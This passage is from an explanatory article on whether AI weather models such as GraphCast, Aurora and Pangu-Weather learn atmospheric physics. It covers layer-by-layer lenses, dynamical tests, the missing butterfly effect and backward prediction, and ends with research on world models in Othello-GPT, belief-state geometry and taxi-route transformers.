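average wavenumber = Σ ℓ P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ),

where P(ℓ) is the strength of the changes at wavenumber ℓ. If three quarters of the strength is at ℓ = 10 and a quarter at ℓ = 50, the average is 20. Half a wavelength, roughly the width of one high or low, is about 20,000 kilometres divided by ℓ. The table gives the average wavenumber for the first guess and the last layer, with the approximate widths.

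| Model | 500 hPa geopotential | Wind near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 13 → 71 (1,500 → 280 km) | 50 → 69 (400 → 290 km) |
| Aurora | 27 → 107 (740 → 190 km) | 72 → 357 (280 → 60 km) |
| ArchesWeather | 12 → 25 (1,700 → 800 km) | 18 → 37 (1,100 → 540 km) |

The scale decreased in every case, but only modestly for wind in GraphCast. In Aurora, it jumped back up when the model switched to its coarsest grid. Some small features also appeared early. GraphCast's first layers produced narrow strips of changed wind along fronts south of Greenland and Iceland, and several later layers strengthened them.

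Beylich and colleagues find this order intuitive because most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, where a model can reduce its loss most. However, the loss depends only on the finished forecast, so it doesn't directly reward any particular order of steps inside the model.

Some of this pattern could also come from the translators. A translator fitted to minimise squared error leaves out whatever it cannot predict from an early vector, and fine detail is the hardest to predict, so early maps would look smooth even if the layers worked on all scales at once. Craig and colleagues provide a check on this because they measured scale in the activation vectors themselves rather than in decoded maps. They also found that GraphCast and Aurora change large scales first and smaller ones later.

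They had expected this from their hypothesis that the layers move each vector towards the minimum of something like free energy. If the layers are thin enough, their combined effect is approximately

dX/ds = v(X, s),

where s is depth in the model and v is the rate at which the vectors change. On the hypothesis, the vectors slow down as they approach the minimum, and Craig and colleagues assume that the largest changes belong to the largest scales. The evidence fits, but it would also fit many other procedures that start with a rough guess and correct it.

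### Balance at large and small scales

A forecast can have small errors in wind and pressure separately and still combine them in a way that the atmosphere doesn't. Away from the equator, large-scale winds are close to geostrophic balance, in which the push from high to low pressure cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂n = f v.

Here ∂Z/∂n is the slope of the pressure surface across the wind. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the gradient-wind equation for hurricanes, which has an extra term for the curved path of the air. At 50 degrees latitude, a wind of 20 metres per second requires a slope of about 23 metres per 100 kilometres.

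Beylich and colleagues calculated the balanced wind from each decoded map and divided the average size of the remaining wind by that of the balanced wind. For patterns wider than about 1,000 kilometres, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers onward in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather it started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the final stage. For smaller patterns, the ratio fell by about 30% from the start to the end of each model and ended close to its value in ERA5. A second measure, of how much the air spreads out or converges relative to how much it rotates, fell by a similar amount for smaller patterns.

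The early balance at large scales is weaker evidence of physical computation than it appears. The equation is linear, so the average of many balanced states is also balanced. A lens that produced a blurred average of possible forecasts would therefore show balance at large scales even if no layer enforced it. The later improvement at small scales is more informative, because blurring alone would not explain why the early maps were out of balance there.

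### A middle layer is not an earlier hour

All the maps decoded from GraphCast are forecasts for six hours ahead. The map from layer 8 is a less accurate forecast for hour six, not a forecast for hour three. But the maps would be for hour six whatever the layers held, because the researchers fitted the translators to the vectors from which the decoder makes the six-hour forecast. If layer 8 did hold the weather at hour three, its translator might have learned to extrapolate to hour six.

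Other evidence makes this unlikely. GraphCast's training data consist of states six hours apart, so training never compared any layer with the weather at hour three. GraphCast's layers also start with large, broad changes and finish with small, fine ones, more like a program that solves an equation by repeatedly correcting a guess. A physics-based model, by contrast, moves the whole atmosphere forward by the same few minutes at every step, at all the scales its grid can represent.

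The cyclone study by Liu and colleagues might suggest that later layers of the model represent later times. In each layer, they chose the feature whose activity best matched the current positions of storms, then checked how well the same activity matched the storms' positions six hours later. For each layer, they took the median difference between the two matches across their five autoencoders. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the later position no better than the current one. From layer 8 onwards it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 it also matched the later pressure pattern better. Intensity showed no clear shift. The shift to later positions is more striking because the researchers had chosen each feature for its match with the current storm.

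But Liu and colleagues compared only two times. If the layers stepped through the six hours evenly, the best match would be near hour three at layer 8 and near hour four and a half at layer 12. If the layers replaced the current position with a forecast one, the intermediate hours would have no special role. Researchers could test this with ERA5's hourly data, but they would need many storms, because a cyclone typically moves only about the distance between two mesh nodes in six hours.

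The finding is compatible with the model having a first guess for hour six before layer 1. One vector can hold both the current weather and a rough forecast, and a feature may track the current weather while a lens extracts the forecast. A cyclone is also small compared with the waves that the first layers adjust, so the model might well determine its future position in later layers.

### How much does the translator add?

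A lens describes a model's computation well only if it uses the vectors in the same way as the model. Belrose and colleagues tested this for language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's own vectors. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. Beylich and colleagues report no such test for weather models. One such test would be to remove the direction in an early layer that the lens uses to place a low-pressure trough, and see whether the full forecast loses the trough.

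The choice of lens also affects when a prediction appears to be finished. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a lens with far fewer adjustable numbers than the tuned lens. By about layer 35 of 48, it came very close to GPT-2 XL's final prediction, closer than the tuned lens came even at the last layer. The steady improvement through GraphCast may therefore partly reflect how much a translator can extract at each depth.

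In April 2026 the Munich group published *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, which describes an open-source tool for exploring activation vectors. The user circles a weather system on a map, and the tool shows which vector entries are most active there, finds other places with similar vectors, and runs a principal component analysis. For the trough over North America, the researchers examined the three entries that contributed most to the main direction. Maps of these entries looked almost the same after layer 4 as after layer 16.

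This agrees with the finding that large scales come first, but it is not independent evidence, because the tool had passed the layer-4 vectors through a translator meant to make them resemble the last layer's vectors. The researchers also found that two entries contributed strongly both to the waves and to humidity near the ground. They suggest that either the waves and the humidity are physically connected or the entries have several unrelated meanings. The second explanation is quite possible, since a single entry need not stand for anything in particular.

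### Do different models converge on one representation?

Beylich and colleagues think the similarities between the three models hint at a "universal underlying representation of the dynamics of the atmosphere". Similarly, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on images and on text are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins become more alike as they become more accurate.

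Two models could both settle pressure before humidity and still arrange their vectors quite differently. Craig and colleagues therefore compared the vectors directly, checking whether the same pairs are similar in both models. They counted only the ten nearest neighbours, because most vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95. GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes, both well above the 0.06 to 0.22 that they cite for language models compared with vision models. The weather-model scores are preliminary and come from single locations in one month.

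Agreement is weakest in the winter mid-latitudes, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Storms and large waves are especially active there, so a shared representation of the atmosphere's dynamics should be useful.

The models also have much in common besides the atmosphere. All three learned from ERA5 with similar losses, and each adds increments to a running total. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) describes Aurora as pretrained on many datasets, including ERA5. The models could have converged on peculiarities of the ERA5 reanalysis or on a convenient way to reduce the same kind of error.

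Some of the similarity may exist before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a related measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. GraphCast and Aurora differ more in design than two transformers do, so design should explain less of their agreement. But untrained networks pass on much of their input, and both models receive the same weather data. Comparing untrained copies of GraphCast and Aurora would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared input.

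Another test, which Beylich and colleagues propose, is whether the differences they found between the models shrink as the models grow larger or train for longer, as the errors of a physics-based model shrink on a finer grid. These differences mostly follow the models' designs, such as the jumps where Aurora and ArchesWeather change grids. If they shrank, the case for a common representation would be stronger, but the models would still share ERA5 as training data. To rule out its influence, researchers would need to make the same comparison with a model trained directly on observations.

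## Do weather models behave as atmospheric physics requires?

A model can represent a hurricane internally and still forecast one that could not exist. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of storms simulated by two AI models. Many of the wind fields looked realistic, but near the storms' centres they departed noticeably from gradient-wind balance, the relation between wind and pressure. That balance roughly held when MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened Hurricane Ida inside GraphCast. Both models also tended to make the inner core too large, especially in stronger storms.

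A search for features would not reveal such faults, so researchers also test how models behave. They choose a situation in which physics gives a known answer and compare the model's forecast with that answer. Situations unlike the training data are the most informative.

### Disturbing an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four tests of this kind. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any state in the training data, and disturbed it in one region. Left alone, the model would have changed the average state too, so they subtracted that change at every step:

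x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, x̄ is the average state, N is one run of the model, and f is a constant push used only in the first test. Suppose the average of a single quantity is 10, and the model turns 10 into 12 and 11 into 14. Subtracting the drift of 2 keeps 10 at 10 and takes 11 to 12, so a disturbance of 1 has grown to 2.

In the real atmosphere, a disturbance spreads at a limited speed. In all four of Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather, the disturbance spread outwards much as theory and earlier simulations would suggest. They had expected the model to spread it over the whole globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents this. Aurora's pollution model came close to doing so when nitrogen oxides added over Beijing changed its forecast for India within 12 hours.

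First they warmed the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. After five days the 500 hPa surface had risen slightly over the heated region. By day 20 a chain of highs and lows extended into both hemispheres, with heights that differed from the average in places by 100 metres or more. Near the heating, the low-level winds formed a pattern that theorists had derived from simplified equations decades earlier, with a rotating circulation on each side of the equator.

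In the second test, a trough east of Japan produced a surface cyclone to its east within two days. Behind it, smaller cyclones then formed, resembling the polar lows that often appear over the North Pacific in winter. Under summer conditions the cyclones were much weaker and no polar lows formed.

The third test was harder. The researchers lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres in one place but left out the winds that normally circle such a hollow. Air should first flow into the hollow, and the Earth's rotation should then turn the flow until it runs around the hollow. After one hour, Pangu-Weather had air flowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn. By six hours it blew almost parallel to the height contours, and the hollow was only 58 metres deep. At 40 degrees latitude, the rotation turns the swing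 of a free pendulum by a quarter circle in

(1/4) × 24 hours / sin 40° ≈ 9 hours,

so the timing is about right. When the researchers repeated the test on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should.

In the last test, the researchers placed a weak low-pressure system in the subtropical Atlantic. Systems less than about 5 hPa below the surrounding pressure did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes and took more northerly tracks. One of the strong systems decayed rapidly when the researchers set its humidity to zero.

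These results are impressive for a model whose training included no equations, but the agreement is mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the forecasts with published studies and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. They also built the disturbances for the cyclone and hurricane tests from correlations in ERA5, so the starting states resembled those that come before real storms. The hollow without wind and the hurricane without moisture are better evidence, because the training data contain nothing like them. Still, Pangu-Weather doesn't explicitly calculate the heat that condensing vapour releases, and its forecast for the dry hurricane may only reflect a learned association between dry air and weak storms.

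### Which starting conditions matter?

A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. Sensitivity analysis checks the reasons by calculating

g = ∂J/∂x₀,

where x₀ is the starting state and J is a number that summarises the forecast, such as the strength of a storm's winds. If g is 0.2 for the humidity at some point, adding one unit of humidity there raises J by about 0.2. For a neural network, researchers can calculate g for every quantity at every point with backpropagation, the method that finds how each weight affects the loss during training. A physics-based model needs a separate program, called an adjoint, which Beucler and colleagues describe as expensive to build and maintain.

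*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model's sensitivities with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model for Xynthia, a destructive cyclone that struck western Europe in 2010. At 36 hours, the two sets of sensitivities had very similar structures, and changes to the starting state based on each had similar effects on the forecast.

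This agreement is stronger evidence than two matching forecasts, because g summarises the effects of a very large number of possible changes to the starting state. The AI model therefore probably did not get Xynthia right by relying on irrelevant parts of that state. But the comparison covers only one storm and one lead time, and agreement on broad structures does not show that the smallest disturbances grow at the right speed.

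### Storms beyond the training data

Early AI models could predict a storm's general course but had trouble with its details. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit northern Europe. All the AI models underestimated the peak winds, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the warm front that curled back around the storm's centre.

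Such errors could come from smoothing or from a lack of comparable storms in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause. They trained a model on data from which they had removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. If the model had learned equations that hold at any wind speed, training on weaker storms might have been enough for it to forecast stronger ones.

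The model did better when its training data included strong storms from a different region, and it showed promise in forecasting such storms where it had no examples of them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability translocation. It also cites a study of Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented there but dynamically similar to events elsewhere. A model with this ability has learned something more general than a separate record of each region's weather. In a model like GraphCast, however, some of the ability comes from the design, which applies the same small networks at every mesh node.

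Translocation cannot help when the data contain no similar event anywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Zhongwei Zhang and others, in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes.

Simulating a warmer climate is a more drastic test of the same kind. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, including some with physics-based components. The developers trained the AI parts on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Given the observed sea surface temperatures, the models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers raised all sea surface temperatures by 2 or 4 °C, the models' predictions diverged. Nobody knows the correct predictions for such an ocean, but because the models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

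Henn and colleagues' protocol also does not allow carbon dioxide as an input in the standard simulations. Because its concentration rises steadily, a model could use it to tell the date and memorise when each major El Niño occurred, instead of learning the physics.

### The missing butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, a small error grows exponentially at a fixed rate. If errors double every two days, an error ten times smaller takes about 6.6 days longer to reach the same size. Each further tenfold reduction in the initial error adds another 6.6 days, without limit.

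Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecast errors grow fastest at the smallest scales, for instance in thunderstorms, and then spread to larger ones. Each reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the gains were four days, then two, then one, and kept halving, they would never total more than eight days. This limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather is the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

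To look for it, researchers run a model many times from almost identical starting states and measure how far the winds drift apart:

DKE = average of ½ (σᵤ² + σᵥ²).

Difference kinetic energy (DKE) is calculated from σᵤ² and σᵥ², the variances of the eastward and northward winds across the runs. In a physics-based model, DKE from the tiniest disturbances grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather lacks this rapid growth. Its disturbances still grow, so it is chaotic in the ordinary sense, but their growth rate doesn't depend on their size.

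Selz and Craig reported in 2026 that models with other designs also lack the effect. In several models that seemed to have it, the rapid growth came from rounding errors in graphics processors and shrank or vanished on ordinary processors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore checked that Pangu-Weather produced identical runs from identical starting states.

The defect matters because forecasters judge uncertainty from the spread of such runs. If small errors grow too slowly, the runs stay too close together and the forecast looks more certain than it is.

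### Models that add their own randomness

Newer models generate a range of forecasts from one starting state by adding random numbers during the calculation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS are purely learned. The fourth model, NeuralGCM-ENS, calculates the large-scale flow with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes.

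In all four models, the differences between forecasts shifted to larger scales over five days, as they should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models do not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well, but the evidence for this is weaker than that suggests. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the three purely learned models had no room for rapid growth, because they started with almost as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum. Only NeuralGCM-ENS started with much less, under a tenth of the ensemble's spread, and it did not catch up.

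The purely learned models had a different problem. Each had a realistic amount of kinetic energy at each scale, but the energy changed in the wrong way. In the middle atmosphere, the net flow of energy should be from smaller scales to larger ones. Over four and a half days, the energy at small scales fell in ECMWF's ensemble and NeuralGCM-ENS, fluctuated around its starting value in FourCastNet 3, and rose in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the random numbers that GenCast and AIFS-ENS draw independently at each point.

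These measurements show how much energy each scale gained or lost, but not where that energy came from or went. ECMWF's starting states also contain small-scale noise from uncertain observations, and some of the fall in its ensemble's energy may be the model smoothing that noise away. Since all the forecasts began on one date, 26 June 2021, the comparison needs repeating in other weather conditions.

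### Forecasting yesterday

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another departure from physics by training models to predict the past. They trained two networks based on Pangu-Weather's design on pairs of ERA5 states 24 hours apart, one to predict the later state from the earlier one and the other to do the reverse. They measured skill by the correlation between predicted and actual differences from normal, with 0.6 as the usual threshold. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, the forward model stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backward model for 6.5.

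The backward model should have failed almost immediately. Friction and mixing continually erase differences in the atmosphere, and running the equations backwards means recovering what they erased. The simplest example is heat spreading along a metal bar. A wave in the temperature shrinks in proportion to

e^(−κk²t),

where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat, t is time and k is larger for shorter waves. Suppose a wave shrinks to a thousandth of its height in an hour. One half as long has four times the exponent, so it shrinks to a trillionth. Backwards, the same factors multiply errors. An error of one millionth in the shorter wave grows to a million within the hour, and the calculation is worthless.

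Observations keep correcting ERA5, which might have made predicting the past easier. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that runs without observations, and predicting the past still worked. In both cases the backward models were less accurate than the forward ones, so the direction of time still made some difference. For ERA5, the gap was largest in the tropics, where heating and mixing are strongest.

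The backward model estimates which earlier state would normally have led to the present one, much as a person might guess from a puddle where an ice cube had been. This breaks no law of thermodynamics, because the model doesn't run the equations in reverse. It is unclear why this works for days when, according to the equations, the necessary details disappear so quickly.

### What happens when the small scales are missing

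Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the backward skill, the missing butterfly effect and the unexpectedly good forecasts to one cause, coarse-graining, which means that the training data leave out small scales, fast changes and some variables. Errors grow fastest and dissipation is strongest at those scales, so a model trained without them learns a calmer and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

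They tested this on a system small enough to record completely. The two-scale Lorenz 96 system has eight slow variables X arranged in a ring, each linked to 32 fast variables Y. With their settings, its equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ,

dYᵢⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢⱼ + Xᵢ.

The slow variables represent large weather systems and the fast ones represent small-scale processes. The terms −Xᵢ and −10Yᵢⱼ damp these variables, with damping ten times stronger for the fast ones. Running time backwards turns damping into growth, and a standard numerical solution then diverges almost at once.

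The researchers trained twelve networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, half to predict forwards and half to predict backwards. Some received only the slow variables and others all 264, with time steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the solver's. Like AI weather models, the networks with the coarsest data made good forecasts and usable predictions of the past, and showed no butterfly effect. With all the variables and the shortest step, the backward predictions diverged, tiny disturbances grew extremely fast, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

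The table gives the measured growth rate of very small errors in the slow variables. One unit of time in this system corresponds to about five days of weather, which gives the approximate times in the last column.

| System | Growth rate per time unit | Time for errors to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 5.5 hours |
| Network, all variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 4.5 hours |
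| Network, slow variables only, shortest step | 3.05 | 39 hours |
| Network, slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 | 43 hours |

Removing the fast variables from the training data slowed error growth to about an eighth of the true rate. Once they were removed, the length of the step made little difference. This is clear evidence that the content of the training data can remove the butterfly effect.

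The link with forecast skill is less clear. At the shortest time step, the network with all the variables made errors in the slow ones that were almost seven times as large as the other network's after a single step, before the errors had time to grow. An ideal learner would have done at least as well with all the variables, since they included everything the other network received. The network probably did worse because its task was harder. Its loss covered 264 standardised variables, of which only 3% were slow. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from imperfect training, with rapid growth making the resulting errors worse.

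### Pangu-Weather one hour at a time

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on a real weather model by using each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own instead of chaining them. With 24-hour steps, the forecast stayed skilful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the forecast stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, but small disturbances grew fast, first at small scales and then at larger ones, as in the butterfly effect.

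A 9.3-day forecast takes about nine runs of the 24-hour network, while a two-day forecast takes 48 runs of the one-hour network. Each run adds its own error, so the one-hour network might lose skill sooner even if coarse-graining had no effect.

The fast growth is also ambiguous, because some of it may be numerical instability that resembles the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real effect. In the Lorenz system, shortening the time step did not restore the butterfly effect when the small scales were missing, and ERA5 lacks most of the atmosphere's small scales. The one-hour network eventually produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and it could become unstable near the poles, a region they left out of the main measurement. In physics-based models, the fastest early growth usually starts near rain, but in the network it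 was not always there.

### Is averaging to blame instead?

An alternative explanation is the loss function used in training. Squared error favours the average of the possible futures, as in the example of rain over two towns, while absolute error, used to train Pangu-Weather, favours the median. A tiny disturbance, such as a butterfly moving its wings, may change which future occurs, but it hardly changes the average of all of them. A model that predicts this average should therefore respond weakly to such disturbances, even if its training data were perfect.

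Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that all twelve Lorenz networks used squared error, yet some had butterfly-like growth. The loss alone therefore doesn't remove the butterfly effect, but averaging could still play a part. When a network receives every variable, the present state determines the next one, so there is nothing to average. When the fast variables are left out, several futures are possible, and the loss favours their average. Coarse-graining and averaging could therefore be two parts of one explanation.

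Their second reply is that models designed to produce sharp individual forecasts, such as GenCast, also lack the effect. This is stronger evidence against the averaging explanation, but the test has a limitation. The researchers gave every run of their own generative model the same random numbers so that only the starting state differed. Such a model may represent small-scale uncertainty mainly through those numbers, and keeping them fixed removes the spread they would produce. The spread that Chen and colleagues found in GenCast's ordinary forecasts fits this interpretation.

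Selz and Craig also suspected the training data, but blamed the way reanalysis combines observations with forecasts. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect was missing with both the PlaSim and Lorenz 96 datasets, neither of which involves reanalysis.

### Interpolation, known equations or new physics?

The models cannot be forecasting from similar past days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find a close enough match for the whole globe, and the models have about 40. The models could still be using a compressed statistical summary of those records. The failure on Category 5 storms supports this explanation, because the model could not extend what it had learned from weaker storms. Translocation is evidence against it, at least if the summary is made separately for each region.

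The idealised tests and the Xynthia study suggest that the models have learned an approximation to the known equations. The strongest evidence is the test with a hollow and no wind, in which Pangu-Weather turned an impossible starting state into a balanced one at about the right speed. The balance that Beylich and colleagues found in decoded middle layers is also consistent with this. But the missing butterfly effect and the skilful predictions of the past are evidence against a hidden solver for the full equations, because errors in such a solver would grow quickly and it would fail when run backwards.

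An approximation that covers only the large scales would explain more of the evidence. Physics-based models also leave out small scales, so their designers add formulas for the average effect of clouds and turbulence on the larger flow. These formulas are a leading source of error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models learn these average effects from data, without the rapid error growth that comes with representing the small scales explicitly. If they are right, AI models contain something close to the third possibility, a new representation of the physics, where meteorologists' formulas are weakest.

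Weather services already use this division of labour. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe hybrid systems that steer a physics-based model towards an AI model's large-scale forecast and calculate the local detail with the physics-based model's equations. These systems benefit from the AI model's skill without anyone having to know how its weights represent the effect of a cloud.

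## Must an accurate predictor have learned the laws behind its data?

A popular argument holds that a model that predicts its data very accurately must have learned the process that generates the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote a version from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". A token is one unit of a sequence, such as a word fragment or a move in a game. Researchers have no complete account of English or the atmosphere to compare with what a model has learned, but they can test the argument on small cases whose exact rules they know, such as board games, street maps and simulated orbits.

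Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use an invented game to show that the second step can fail. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if its column has room. Now take a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which no column is full is

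(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

In all of these positions, whatever the model picks is legal.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if a model allows exactly the legal moves in every position, it allows exactly the legal games. The argument from success therefore works for perfect prediction of this kind, but a model can come within 1% of perfection without any information about the board.

### A board inside a model of Othello

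In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves such as "A4". To identify legal moves, the model needs the current colour of each disc, which can change many times during a game and isn't given in the lists.

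Li and colleagues trained probes that could decode the state of each square from the model's activation vectors. When they edited the vectors so that the probes decoded a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board, which shows that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

These first probes had to be non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes succeed if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board.

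Other networks learn something similar. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

The training games make a large difference, however. Li and colleagues trained one model on random legal moves and another on championship games, and both were good at predicting legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on them, the model trained on random moves kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a model of their games can predict well without learning what happens after the moves they avoid.

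### What an optimal predictor has to track

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, but in many other processes an observer can only estimate the hidden state. A hidden Markov model describes such a process as moving at random between hidden states and emitting a visible token at each step.

Suppose the weather is always in a settled or an unsettled spell, but an observer sees only whether each day is wet or dry. A day is wet with probability 0.2 in a settled spell and 0.8 in an unsettled one. After each day, the spell changes with probability 0.1. The table T(wet) gives the probability that today is wet and tomorrow is in a settled spell, and the same for an unsettled spell.

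| Today's spell | Tomorrow settled | Tomorrow unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Unsettled | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The observer's belief is a pair of probabilities, η = (settled, unsettled). After token x, the optimal new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

If η starts at (0.5, 0.5) and we observe a wet day, the first entry becomes 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.13, and the second becomes 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.37. Dividing both by their sum, 0.50, gives (0.26, 0.74). The chance of rain tomorrow is then 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8, or about 64%.

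A second wet day raises the probability of an unsettled spell to 0.84, and a dry day after that lowers it to 0.55. If the same three days come in the order dry, wet, wet, the probability is 0.77. Counting wet days is therefore not enough for optimal prediction.

When a process has three hidden states, an observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs the observer can reach may form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal for a process called Mess3 and trained a small transformer on its tokens. They then used linear regression to find a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space, and the activations projected onto it closely matched the fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the regression alone had not created the shape.

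The result is striking because the theory specified a complicated shape in advance. But in Mess3, the belief contains no more information than the next-token prediction. The same is true in the weather example, where b is the probability of an unsettled spell and the chance of rain is 0.2 + 0.6b. A model that represented only the chance of rain would therefore appear to represent the belief.

A stronger test needs cases where different beliefs about the data's underlying state lead to the same next prediction. For example, an observer might see a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and then a random 0 or 1, without knowing where in the cycle it started. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next digit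 would treat the two cases alike, so it would do worse one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested a more complicated process of this type, with 36 beliefs. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. This is good evidence that the model kept information about tokens beyond the next one. They found this information only when they combined the vectors from all layers.

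Even so, the result does not identify a unique hidden process. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and the geometry Shai and colleagues expect is that of a minimal one. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A model needs certain information to predict optimally, but it can represent that information in different ways. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model computes its beliefs with the update rule.

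Later work extends the finding to models not trained on such processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions stayed accurate when the researchers set the part of the vectors that represents the belief to the right one, and became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief.

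The predictions alone would not have shown this, because Qwen3.5-9B's median accuracy in each family of processes matched that of a simple predictor that looks back only three to five letters. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) also found beliefs in a model trained on more natural text, but they were noisier than an optimal observer's. The theory also doesn't predict how a model will generalise to sequences outside its training data, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out.

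### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues looked for failures of generalisation using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They turned taxi journeys into sequences that give the origin, the destination and then each direction of travel, such as N or SW. They trained separate transformers on shortest paths, on paths that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks.

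All three models named a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. Without detours, at least 96% of their routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether a model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of two different situations. They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might.

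| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths (2.9 million) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Varied shortest paths (31 million) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks (91 million) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

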